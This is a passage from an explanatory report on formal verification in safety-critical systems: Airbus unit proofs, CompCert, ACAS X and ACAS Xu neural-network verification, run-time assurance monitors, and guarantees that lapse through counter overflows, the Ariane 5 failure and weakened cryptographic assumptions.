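These proofs replaced two labour-intensive kinds of unit test, one with normal inputs and one with inputs outside the normal range. DO-178B had no rules for such a replacement, so Airbus had to agree it with the certification authorities as an alternative method. DO-333 later made it a regular option.

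When one function calls another, the tool replaces the called function with a stand-in. This keeps each proof small but can miss mismatches between functions. For example, if one function correctly returns a height in feet and its caller treats the number as metres, both can fulfil their contracts while the program is wrong. In 2009 Airbus was developing a method called integration proof, which covers a function together with everything it calls, but Souyris and colleagues knew of no affordable way to prove whole programs against their requirements.

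The contracts also leave some assumptions unstated. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) points out that unit proofs in Frama-C, the toolbox Airbus chose to succeed Caveat, assume that pointers are valid, that two pointers do not refer to the same memory, and that arithmetic never overflows. For example, a contract might require a function to return a number larger than its input *x*. If the code returns *x* + 1, the proof is trivial for mathematical integers. But a 32-bit signed integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and adding one to that value has no defined result in C. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes how Airbus uses Astrée to analyse the whole program and check that such overflows and invalid pointers cannot occur. One proof thus provides evidence for the assumptions of another, and this evidence is much stronger than a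 reviewer's opinion that they are reasonable.

Airbus still used tests to verify high-level requirements, because it wrote them in ordinary language and many of them involve timing and hardware. Tests that run the software on a new aircraft's computer also expose faults in the computer itself, which Airbus often develops almost from scratch alongside the software. If Airbus had replaced too many of these tests with proofs, it would have found hardware defects later.

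### Trying to prove the aircraft-level requirement

Airbus did try proofs at the level of system design, with mixed results. Its engineers design flight controls in SCADE, a graphical language precise enough for a tool to generate C code from the design. *Model Checking Flight Control Systems* (Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial in which engineers applied model checking to 135 detailed requirements for the A400M. Model checking detected errors no better than the usual simulator tests and took two to three times as long. A likely reason it detected errors no better is that the detailed requirements closely resembled the design, so a mistake in one would tend to recur in the other.

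A more abstract requirement gave a better result. Ground spoilers are panels on an aircraft's wings that rise after landing to reduce lift and make the wheel brakes more effective, but they must not extend in flight. An early A380 design had a flaw in this function that simulator tests missed and laboratory tests later revealed. Bochot and colleagues ran a model checker on the flawed design. It found the scenario the testers had found and a second one, in which the same flaw appeared during a quite different flight path. Engineers could have caught the flaw earlier this way, though in this study they already knew it was there.

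Proving the corrected design took about 48 hours of computing. To make the problem manageable, the team excluded sensor faults and computer resets and assumed that the wheels always turned at the same speed, which it acknowledged was unrealistic.

The hardest step was defining "flying". The software calculates whether the aircraft is on the ground. If the safety property uses the same calculation, the proof will succeed even if that calculation is wrong. The engineers therefore had to find an independent definition in terms of the inputs to a small part of the design. Testers don't need such a definition, because the flight simulator tracks the aircraft's actual position.

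### What replaces structural coverage

DO-178 requires engineers to measure which parts of the code their tests have exercised, a check called structural coverage. If some code never ran, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose. A proof does not run the code, so this measure does not apply to it. DO-333 sets out four activities instead. Brown, Delseny and colleagues explained them in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), while their committee was still drafting DO-333.

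**Cover.** Engineers show that a proof exists for every formal requirement. They must also justify each assumption that the proofs rest on.

Engineers show that the requirements are **complete**, meaning that they specify an output for every possible input and the input conditions for every output. Suppose the requirements for a train door are that the program releases it below 1 km/h and keeps it locked above 1 km/h. They don't cover exactly 1 km/h, and a tool can find this gap automatically. If engineers cannot show that the requirements are complete, they must go back to measuring structural coverage.

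To verify dataflow, engineers show that outputs depend only on the inputs the design allows. A door release that also depended on cabin temperature would fail this check.

Engineers look for **extraneous** code, which is code that no requirement calls for. A unit proof limits how reachable code can affect a function's results, because those results must match the contract. The proof doesn't constrain unreachable code, because any contract is trivially true of code that never runs. Computability theory rules out a practical tool that finds all such code without overwhelming the user with false alarms. DO-333 therefore leaves the task to human review or non-formal analysis.

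None of these activities can find every missing requirement. Suppose nobody wrote down that only the doors on the platform side may open. The contract still gives an output for every combination of speed and crew request, so the completeness check succeeds. A tool can compare one formal statement with another, but it cannot detect a requirement that nobody wrote down. Moy and Ledinot accept this limit and rely on people to review the contracts.

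### Robustness at Dassault

Dassault Aviation, which makes Falcon business jets, has experimented since 2004 with proving that software is robust, meaning that it keeps working correctly when its inputs are abnormal. A tool generates Dassault's flight-control code from diagrams, in units averaging about 50,000 lines. Engineers attach a few hundred assertions to the diagrams, and about 90% of these state that a value must stay within a range.

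Frama-C proves about 85% of the assertions by abstract interpretation. Suppose an input angle normally lies between −30 and 30 degrees, the program doubles it, and a library function accepts values from −90 to 90. The tool computes that the doubled angle lies between −60 and 60, so the assertion holds. Engineers widen the input range to cover abnormal values. If the range is −50 to 50, the doubled angle can reach 100 and the proof fails, so the design needs a limiter or some other protection. Deductive proof deals with the remaining assertions.

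Dassault had never tested these internal assertions. Its engineers found such tests costly and inconclusive, and instead argued by hand that no input could violate an assertion. The proofs therefore mechanised this manual analysis. They cover more code at once than Airbus's unit proofs, but prove much simpler properties.

### Where the savings came from

Both companies call proof cost-effective but have published few figures, of which Dassault's are the clearest. An expert needs about a month to set up the analysis of a program. The manual argument also takes about a month, so proof saves no time on the first release. The manual work has to be repeated for every release, but other engineers can rerun and update the proof without the expert until the algorithms change substantially. Dassault puts the saving at roughly one person-month per later release, which comes to about four person-months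 over five releases.

Airbus likewise attributes its savings largely to maintenance, when engineers can rerun proofs after a change. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that Airbus has not released financial estimates. It cites industry surveys with typical savings of 30–50%, but those figures are not specific to Airbus. In the early Caveat trials, the time saved was about 20% for one kind of code, which consisted of simple checks like those on uploaded files.

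After more than a decade of such work, verification still accounted for about 70% of Airbus's software development costs. Brahmi and colleagues explain that preparing inputs for the proof tools used up much of the expected saving, because the designs were informal. Airbus therefore made the designs formal from the start in its next process. Engineers write each function's contract in a purpose-built language, and a compiler turns it into input for either a proof or a test. They can switch a difficult function from proof to testing without rewriting its requirements. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018 it had not reached this target. The team had no definite measurements yet, but was confident of a 50% gain in productivity on its first two projects.

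In *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (2020), Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues report results from two years of use. About 60 developers wrote 3,315 C functions and proved 98.5% of them. Only 75 functions needed interactive proof, and about one in ten needed a hand-written loop invariant. The developers tested the remaining C functions and 230 assembly routines, so proofs covered about 92% of all routines. Each developer first took a 12-day course, whereas engineers had needed one week of training for Caveat. Airbus made the process mandatory for new in-house products.

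According to the same presentation, developers sometimes wrote the code before the contract. This is dangerous because a contract that describes finished code will repeat any mistakes in the code, and the proof will succeed anyway.

### From source code to machine code

A unit proof is about C code, but DO-178 requires evidence about the executable. Brown and colleagues' guidance therefore adds an objective for proofs on source code: showing that the proven properties still hold after compilation. At first, Airbus analysed the compiler's output and the effects of its settings. Comparing the binary with the source is easier when both have the same structure, so engineers restrict the language features they use and choose compiler settings that preserve that structure. This limits how far the compiler can speed up the program.

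CompCert, a C compiler developed at the French research institute Inria, removes much of this conflict. Its developers proved once, for all programs, that the code it produces behaves as the C source specifies, even after optimisation. The evidence is therefore a theorem about the compiler, whereas Line 14's engineers had compared the output of two translators.

Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues evaluated CompCert on flight-control software of the most critical class and compared the worst-case running times of the code it produced with those of code from Airbus's existing compiler. By 2018 Airbus was introducing CompCert on operational projects, where it replaced the usual analysis that traces binary code back to the source. A new computer for ATR's regional aircraft was one of the next projects due to use it. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the multi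 function computer new generation* reports that CompCert has since passed qualification for that computer, and that proofs about source code can now replace some tests of the executable.

CompCert's theorem applies only to programs whose behaviour the C language defines. A program that reads past the end of an array has no defined behaviour for a compiler to preserve, so Airbus needs Astrée's result before it can extend a unit proof to the binary. The theorem also relies on a model of what the processor's instructions do, just as aiT relies on a model of how long they take. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory for executable code and to remain the main way of verifying it.

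## Aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS X and its neural-network version

ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to succeed TCAS, which all large passenger aircraft must carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X's decisions come from a computer's optimisation, whereas the metro and Airbus engineers could prove programs against requirements and designs that people had thought through and written. *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017) describes ACAS X as a last resort for when all other safety measures have failed.

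### A table computed by optimisation

ACAS X is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It can issue 16 vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and a "clear of conflict" message, which requires no action. Its designers also wanted few alerts, because pilots would not accept a system that kept interrupting them.

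The designers expressed both aims as scores in a Markov decision process, a model that assigns probabilities to what the aircraft will do next, with or without an advisory. A near collision gets a large negative score, and an advisory gets a small one. A computer calculates the expected score of every advisory in every situation. Suppose a near collision scores −1,000,000 and an advisory −10. If the chance of a near collision is 1 in 10,000 without an advisory and 1 in 100,000 with one, staying silent scores −100 and the advisory scores −20, so the system issues the advisory. If both chances are a hundred times smaller, staying silent scores −1 and the advisory about −10, so the system stays silent, although an advisory would be slightly safer.

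The results go into a table. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between neighbouring entries, adjusts the scores for factors such as nearby ground, and picks the best advisory. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examined a version with about 648.6 billion combinations of distance, height, speed and previous advisory. Nobody had written a requirement for each combination, so the table had no contract like the ones Airbus writes for C functions.

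### Proving when an advisory is safe

Jeannin and colleagues, working with the ACAS X developers, built a separate model of an encounter between two aircraft and proved in which situations each advisory is safe. Their model is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines continuous motion, described by differential equations, with discrete events such as a new advisory. It rests on these assumptions:

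- ACAS X knows the position and speed of both aircraft exactly.
- The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The pilot's own aircraft may change its vertical speed but does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to comply within a stated delay, usually 5 seconds, and then accelerates towards the advised vertical speed at a quarter of gravity or more.

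A simplified example shows how much the delay matters. Two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, 25 seconds from their closest approach. ACAS X advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. If the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and the aircraft reaches this rate at once, it climbs for 20 seconds and passes 500 ft above the intruder. With other delays, the same advisory gives other results:

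| Pilot delay | Time spent climbing | Vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 500 ft |
| 10 seconds | 15 seconds | 375 ft |
| 15 seconds | 10 seconds | 250 ft |
| 21 seconds | 4 seconds | 100 ft |
| 23 seconds | 2 seconds | 50 ft |

At 21 seconds the aircraft are at the limit of a near collision. If a pilot takes 23 seconds to respond, a proof that assumes a 5-second delay is still valid, but it does not apply to that flight.

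In the full model, the aircraft builds up its climb at a quarter of gravity, which reduces the separation by about 39 ft, to 461 ft. The model also allows the pilot to accelerate up or down at a third of gravity during the delay. A pilot who pushes the nose down for those 5 seconds loses 134 ft and is then descending at 54 ft per second. Even if the pilot then complies fully with the advisory, the aircraft is still about 18 ft below the intruder's height when they meet. The advisory therefore fails under the full model, although it gave 500 ft of separation in the simple calculation.

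The proof uses a general form of this calculation. For a climb advisory and an intruder in level flight, let *r* be the horizontal distance in feet, *c* the closing speed, *h* the intruder's height above the pilot's aircraft at the start, and *z(t)* the lowest height that a complying aircraft can have after *t* seconds. The advisory is safe if, at every future time *t*:

```
|r − c × t| > 500   or   h < z(t) − 100
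```

The aircraft are then either far enough apart horizontally, or the intruder is more than 100 ft below. The situations that satisfy this condition form the advisory's safe region. Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that no near collision can occur if an encounter starts in a safe region and every later advisory is also safe when ACAS X issues it. They also proved that the condition is equivalent to a second version without "at every future time", so a computer can check it for a particular situation with simple arithmetic.

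This theorem has no time limit, because it requires each advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. But ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory, such as "do not climb", and strengthens it a few seconds later if necessary. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore added regions with a finite horizon in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). In these regions, the proof rules out a near collision only for a stated number of seconds.

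A short guarantee is of little use by itself, since an aircraft can be safe for five seconds and still be unable to avoid a collision just afterward. Jeannin and colleagues therefore added a second condition, that a stronger or opposite advisory must still be able to prevent the collision when the time runs out. They call an advisory that meets both conditions "safeable".

### Comparing the proof with the real table

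The researchers then checked the table's advisory at every stored combination. They counted an entry as a counterexample if its advisory failed the safety condition and another available advisory would have met it. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, 2.3% of the entries, or about 15.2 billion, were counterexamples. The other 97.7% were safe or had no provably safe alternative. These percentages are not weighted by how often aircraft get into each situation, so they don't estimate the risk per flight.

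In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second. The intruder is 4,000 ft away and 1,200 ft higher, descending at the same rate, and the two will be closest in 22 seconds. If nobody intervenes, they pass through the same height after 12 seconds, while still far apart horizontally, and are more than 1,000 ft apart vertically at their closest approach. However, the table advises "do not climb", which causes a near collision. The pilot levels off after gaining another 155 ft, the intruder descends to 89 ft above the pilot's original height, and they pass 67 ft apart.

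The researchers traced this behaviour largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers began improving. The 2016 paper reports that the developers had also found a similar case by simulation, so the flaw could be discovered without the proof.

Many of the other counterexamples were false alarms, because ACAS X would have corrected its advice in time. Under the safeable condition, the count fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The remaining counterexamples were more serious. In one, both aircraft are descending and the table advises the pilot to keep descending. The pilot is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute and the strongest advisory is 2,500, so no later advice to descend can create enough separation. Switching to a climb later would also fail, although an immediate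 climb would have worked.

Jeannin and colleagues call this comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. It took about eight days on a 480-core cluster and covered only the stored entries. Between entries, interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best choice at any surrounding entry. The comparison also left out the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight. The theorem therefore covers the safe regions, but no theorem covers the installed system.

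The assumption about the intruder's movement is another weakness. In the simplified example, if the intruder starts to climb at the same moment and rate as the pilot's aircraft, all 500 ft of separation is lost. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer point out that earlier analyses severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres, which limits their guarantees in real encounters.

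### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

ACAS Xu, a variant for unmanned aircraft, gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its lookup table was very large, so researchers proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks, which took up about a thousandth of the space. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the advisories. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height.

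These networks became the standard test for neural-network verification after Guy Katz and colleagues used them to evaluate their solver, *Reluplex* (2017). Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. They tested, for example, whether the network advises a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. To prove such a property, the solver searches for an input that violates it. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

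The difficulty comes from the neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is therefore on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. For any given set of neurons that are on, the network reduces to linear formulas, which are easy to solve.

Consider a network with one input *x* between −2 and 3 and two neurons. The first computes ReLU(*x*), the second computes ReLU(*x* − 1), and the output is the first minus the second. The property is that the output never exceeds 1. There are four cases:

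- Both neurons are off, so the output is 0.
- Only the first is on. Then *x* lies between 0 and 1, and the output is *x*.
- Both are on, so the output is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.
- Only the second is on. This would require *x* to be below 0 and above 1, so it cannot happen.

The property holds in every possible case. Each additional neuron doubles the number of cases, so 300 neurons give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle for earlier solvers.

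According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), Reluplex treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a neuron into "on" and "off" cases only when repairs are not enough. In the small example, one split on the second neuron settles the question. If *x* is at most 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1. If *x* is greater than 1, both neurons must be on, and the output is exactly 1. Even with fewer splits, Reluplex's original running times on ACAS Xu ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

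### What current verifiers manage

Today's tools solve these problems quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 186 ACAS Xu problems, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools solved all of them, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed only about two seconds. Like most of the best tools, it computes ranges for the values inside the network and splits the problem when the ranges are too wide. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, which means that in about a quarter of the cases the network did not have the property its designers wanted.

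Verifiers can also handle much larger networks if the property is narrow enough. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each property concerned only small changes to the pixels of one picture. It settled 123 of 200 problems on small vision transformers, which have the same basic architecture as language models but only two or three layers. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and cautions that it may not expose a faulty verifier, because the team removed most of the problems with known counterexamples.

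Verifiers can give wrong results in practice. In the main part of the competition, the organisers counted one incorrect result against α,β-CROWN, 10 against ACT and 94 against NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These counts include counterexamples that a tool claimed to have found but did not supply. Most verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, whereas a computer runs the network with rounded ones, so an answer near the boundary can change with the software that runs the network. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce proofs for their positive results. A small, separate program could then check the proofs, so the verifier would no longer need to be trusted.

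### Good outputs, unsafe flights

A correct proof about a network's individual outputs does not show that aircraft stay apart, because a collision depends on a series of outputs and on how the aircraft moves between them. Proofs about metro software likewise did not by themselves show that trains stay apart. Suppose the proven property is that the network always advises a turn when an intruder is ahead. A network that alternates between strong left and strong right every second satisfies this property, but the aircraft turns three degrees one way and three degrees back, and flies almost straight towards the intruder.

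Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this whole loop of networks and aircraft. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, so better sensors could not fix any unsafe behaviour they found.

Their method works backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collision states into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, a program computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advisory that led to the collision. It repeated this step until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, the program rounded positions, speeds and angles before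 passing them to the networks.

The program usually found a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding and confirmed that the original networks failed too. In one case, a fast intruder comes up from behind while the unmanned aircraft is already moving out of its way, and the system turns the aircraft back into the intruder's path. In another, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the network's input for the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, even though both values represent the same direction.

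Random simulation was much less effective. In level flight, batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged about 17 collisions. When the aircraft were also converging vertically, most batches contained none. Even 150 million simulations of each kind missed the more extreme combinations of speeds that the backward search had found.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a much narrower range of conditions. With the unmanned aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no collisions. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, it found collisions again. The proof applies only to the system with rounding and to separation checked once a second. An engineer could build the rounding into the product, which would make its advice slightly worse, and the proof would then apply to the system that flies.

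### A simple monitor and a backup

Engineers can use run-time assurance, in which a simple program overrides a complicated controller's dangerous commands, instead of proving the controller itself safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its classic form, the Simplex architecture, in which a verified monitor and switch stand between an unverified controller and the aircraft. When the monitor detects that the controller is about to break a safety limit, it hands control to a verified backup.

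The central concept is the recoverable set, *R*. It contains only safe states, and from any state in *R* the backup can keep the aircraft within *R*. Let *x* be the current state, *u* the controller's proposed command, and *T* the time until the next check. Reach(*x*, *u*, *T*) is the set of all states that the aircraft could pass through in that time. The rule is:

```
if Reach(x, u, T) ⊆ R
    then apply u
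    else apply the backup's command
```

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a simpler version that predicts a single next state. The full set is needed when wind or sensor error makes the prediction uncertain. Safety follows by induction, because the aircraft starts in *R* and either the check or the backup keeps it there in each interval. The argument doesn't depend on how the controller chooses *u*, so the controller can be a neural network of any size. Some wrappers for AI agents rely on the same idea.

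Suppose an aircraft is descending at 200 ft per second towards flat ground, and its backup manoeuvre can slow the descent by 50 ft per second every second. The aircraft then needs 4 seconds and 400 ft to level off. The monitor checks once a second. At 800 ft, the aircraft will be at 600 ft by the next check and can still recover from there, so the monitor lets the controller continue. At 600 ft, it would be at 400 ft by the next check, with no margin left, so the backup takes over and levels off at 200 ft. If the aircraft can manage only half the assumed deceleration, it needs 800 ft to level off and hits the ground, even though the monitor and switch worked as designed.

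Auto GCAS, an automatic system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, works on this principle. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The US Air Force introduced it on the F-16 in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. That record is good evidence that the system works in practice, but it does not include needless interventions or accidents the system failed to prevent.

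Avoiding the ground is easier than avoiding another aircraft because the ground does not move. Jeannin and colleagues suggested adding a check of this type to ACAS X, which would replace any advisory outside its safe region with a safe one. But their comparison also found more than 10 billion table entries for which no advisory was provably safe, so in those situations a monitor would have no provably safe advisory to switch to. If the intruder can also turn or climb at will, the backup is guaranteed to recover from even fewer situations.

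Computing *R* is often the hardest part, and researchers have begun to train neural networks to represent it. A verifier must then show that the backup never leaves the set, for every state and not just for one network output. Three tools in VNN-COMP 2026 solved all 12 problems of this kind, which covered simple control tasks with two to six state variables. They proved six of the sets correct and found errors in the other six.

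### Aviation rules for machine learning

DO-178, the software standard behind Airbus's proofs, calls for engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement. Nobody can do this for the individual weights of a neural network. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. In 2024 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, issued guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The guidance covers only systems whose training ends before they enter service.

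EASA had also studied formal proof for this purpose with Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, and they published a joint report in 2023. Collins contributed a related set of problems to VNN-COMP, using networks that estimate the remaining working life of a mechanical part. One property is that small errors in a few sensor readings change the estimate only slightly. Another is that the estimate moves in the right direction when a reading gets steadily worse. Seven tools in the 2026 competition settled all 62 problems, and 17 of the properties were false. Both kinds of property apply only near particular recorded measurements, so even a full set of proofs would leave most of the network's possible inputs uncovered.

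## Guarantees that stop holding: restart limits, Ariane 5 and weakened cryptography

The proofs about collision avoidance held only for certain speeds, delays and sensor readings. Guarantees can also stop holding over time, even when the reasoning behind them is correct. A counter may run out of numbers, engineers may reuse the software in a vehicle that moves differently, or someone may discover how to solve a mathematical problem that everyone had assumed was too hard.

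### Restarting the Boeing 787 and the Airbus A350

In 2015 Boeing told the FAA about a fault found in laboratory testing of the 787's generator control units. A software counter in each unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into failsafe mode. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2015), a binding order to airlines, warned that if the four main units had started up together, they would all enter failsafe mode at once. The aircraft would then lose all its alternating-current power, even in mid-flight. Having four units would not prevent this, because they shared the same fault and the same starting time.

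The FAA did not publish the size of the counter, but the figure fits a signed 32-bit integer that counts hundredths of a second. Such a counter overflows after 2³¹ ticks:

```
2^31 ticks                = 2,147,483,648 hundredths of a second
2,147,483,648 / 100       = 21,474,836 seconds
21,474,836 / 86,400       = 248.6 days
```

The claim "the counter always shows the time since power-on" is therefore false, but it becomes true if we add the condition that the unit has been on for less than 248 days. Engineers could prove the conditional claim by induction, because the counter starts at zero and each tick within that period adds one without overflowing. A proof tool that models 32-bit arithmetic would also show that the condition is necessary, because without a limit on running time, nobody can prove that the counter stays within its range. A tool that ignores overflow, like the one behind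 Airbus's unit proofs, would accept the false claim.

Somebody then has to make the condition true. The FAA ordered airlines to switch off each aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take one hour of work. The counter ticks 1,036,800,000 times in 120 days, or 48% of its range. An airline that missed one shutdown but made the next on time would restart the units on day 240, still eight days before the overflow. Because the order left the code unchanged, the guarantee depended on maintenance staff, and an assessor would need to check their records as well as the software.

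The A350's limit was much shorter. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1* (2018) reports that some avionics systems lost contact with the aircraft's network in service. Analysis showed that this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power, a little over six days. The effects ranged from a loss of redundancy to the complete loss of particular functions. EASA required a restart at least every 149 hours, the same figure, so any safety margin had to be already included in it.

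Both authorities treated the restarts as a temporary measure. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the earlier order and gave airlines 12 months to install new software in all six of a 787's generator control units. Once every unit had the software and had passed a check, the aircraft no longer needed the restarts. At Boeing's request, the FAA also let airlines install later versions without applying for permission each time, provided those versions were approved as replacements and as part of the aircraft's certified design. A350 operators could likewise end the restarts with a software update.

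### A rocket with a different trajectory

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. According to *Ariane 501* (1996), a European Space Agency press release, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. An inquiry board traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

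The software converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, and on this flight it was too large. The conversion was unprotected, so the error shut down the processor. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The failed unit then sent diagnostic data to the rocket's main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

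The engineers had considered this kind of error. They had identified seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was correct for Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the horizontal-velocity variable well within range. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so if the variable peaked at, say, 10,000 on Ariane 4, less than a third of the limit, it could reach 50,000 on Ariane 5. The calculation also served no purpose in flight. It aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement inherited from Ariane 4, where the extra running time made it easier to resume an interrupted countdown.

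The reasoning about the three variables was an engineering analysis, not a machine-checked proof, so no formal proof failed on Ariane 5. But a proof could have failed to protect the rocket in the same way. Its precondition would have been that the variable that overflowed stays between −32,768 and 32,767. The theorem would have been true for both rockets, but it would not have protected Ariane 5 because the precondition was false there.

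A formal contract would at least have put the assumption in writing. The board found no direct justification for the decision in the source code, and it thought the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. But a written precondition helps only if someone checks it against the new setting. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. The board wanted to require a declaration of operating restrictions for every mission-critical device.

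### When a hard problem gets easier

Web browsers use a protocol called TLS 1.3 to set up encrypted connections. The connection begins with a handshake, in which both sides agree on secret keys. Dowling, Fischlin and colleagues proved in *A cryptographic analysis of the TLS 1.3 handshake protocol* (2021) that these keys have the intended security properties. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, including that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve.

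One well-known problem of this type is to find the power *x* for which 5ˣ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The answer is 6, because 5⁶ is 15,625, which is 679 × 23 + 8. Trying each power in turn works for numbers this small but would take far too long for numbers hundreds of digits long, so security depends on nobody having a much faster method.

The proof itself is a reduction. It shows how to turn any successful attack on the protocol into a way of solving the hard problem, so if nobody can solve the problem, no attack of the kind modelled can succeed. The result is usually a bound on probabilities, which in simplified form might be:

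```
P(attack succeeds) ≤ 1,000 × P(attacker solves the problem)
```

If an attacker has one chance in 10²⁰ of solving the problem, the attack has at most one chance in 10¹⁷ of succeeding. If someone then discovers a method that solves the problem one time in a hundred, the bound rises to 10, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. The theorem is still true but no longer provides a guarantee, although this alone does not prove that an attack will succeed.

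On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell from the statement whether the findings affect any assumption behind the TLS 1.3 proof. According to the companies, the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies nevertheless now plan to switch their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

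The discovery changed what an attacker might know but left the mathematics the same. A fast method may have existed for decades while nobody could use it. Users of encryption depend on nobody being able to use such a method, and they can't find out whether that is still true by inspecting their own systems.

The replacement standards also rest on assumptions, and a separate set of Anthropic results has weakened confidence in some of them. These results concern lattice problems, which underlie two of the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and far too much computation to be run. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

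The concern is how quickly the number of steps in an attack grows with the size of the problem, *n*. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If it takes *n* to the power log₂ *n*, the number rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. The new attack has the second kind of growth, but additional factors mean it takes vastly more steps at the sizes now in use. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will make the standards any easier to break.

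CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. In a well-designed hybrid, an attacker has to break both schemes, so the guarantee still holds if one assumption fails. CIRG also advises building systems in which engineers can replace a scheme quickly. US agencies gave similar advice on 2 December. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but told operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use and to deal with equipment that nobody can update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

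Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. The announcement about cryptography that people already rely on followed just over four months later.

### What should end a guarantee about an AI system

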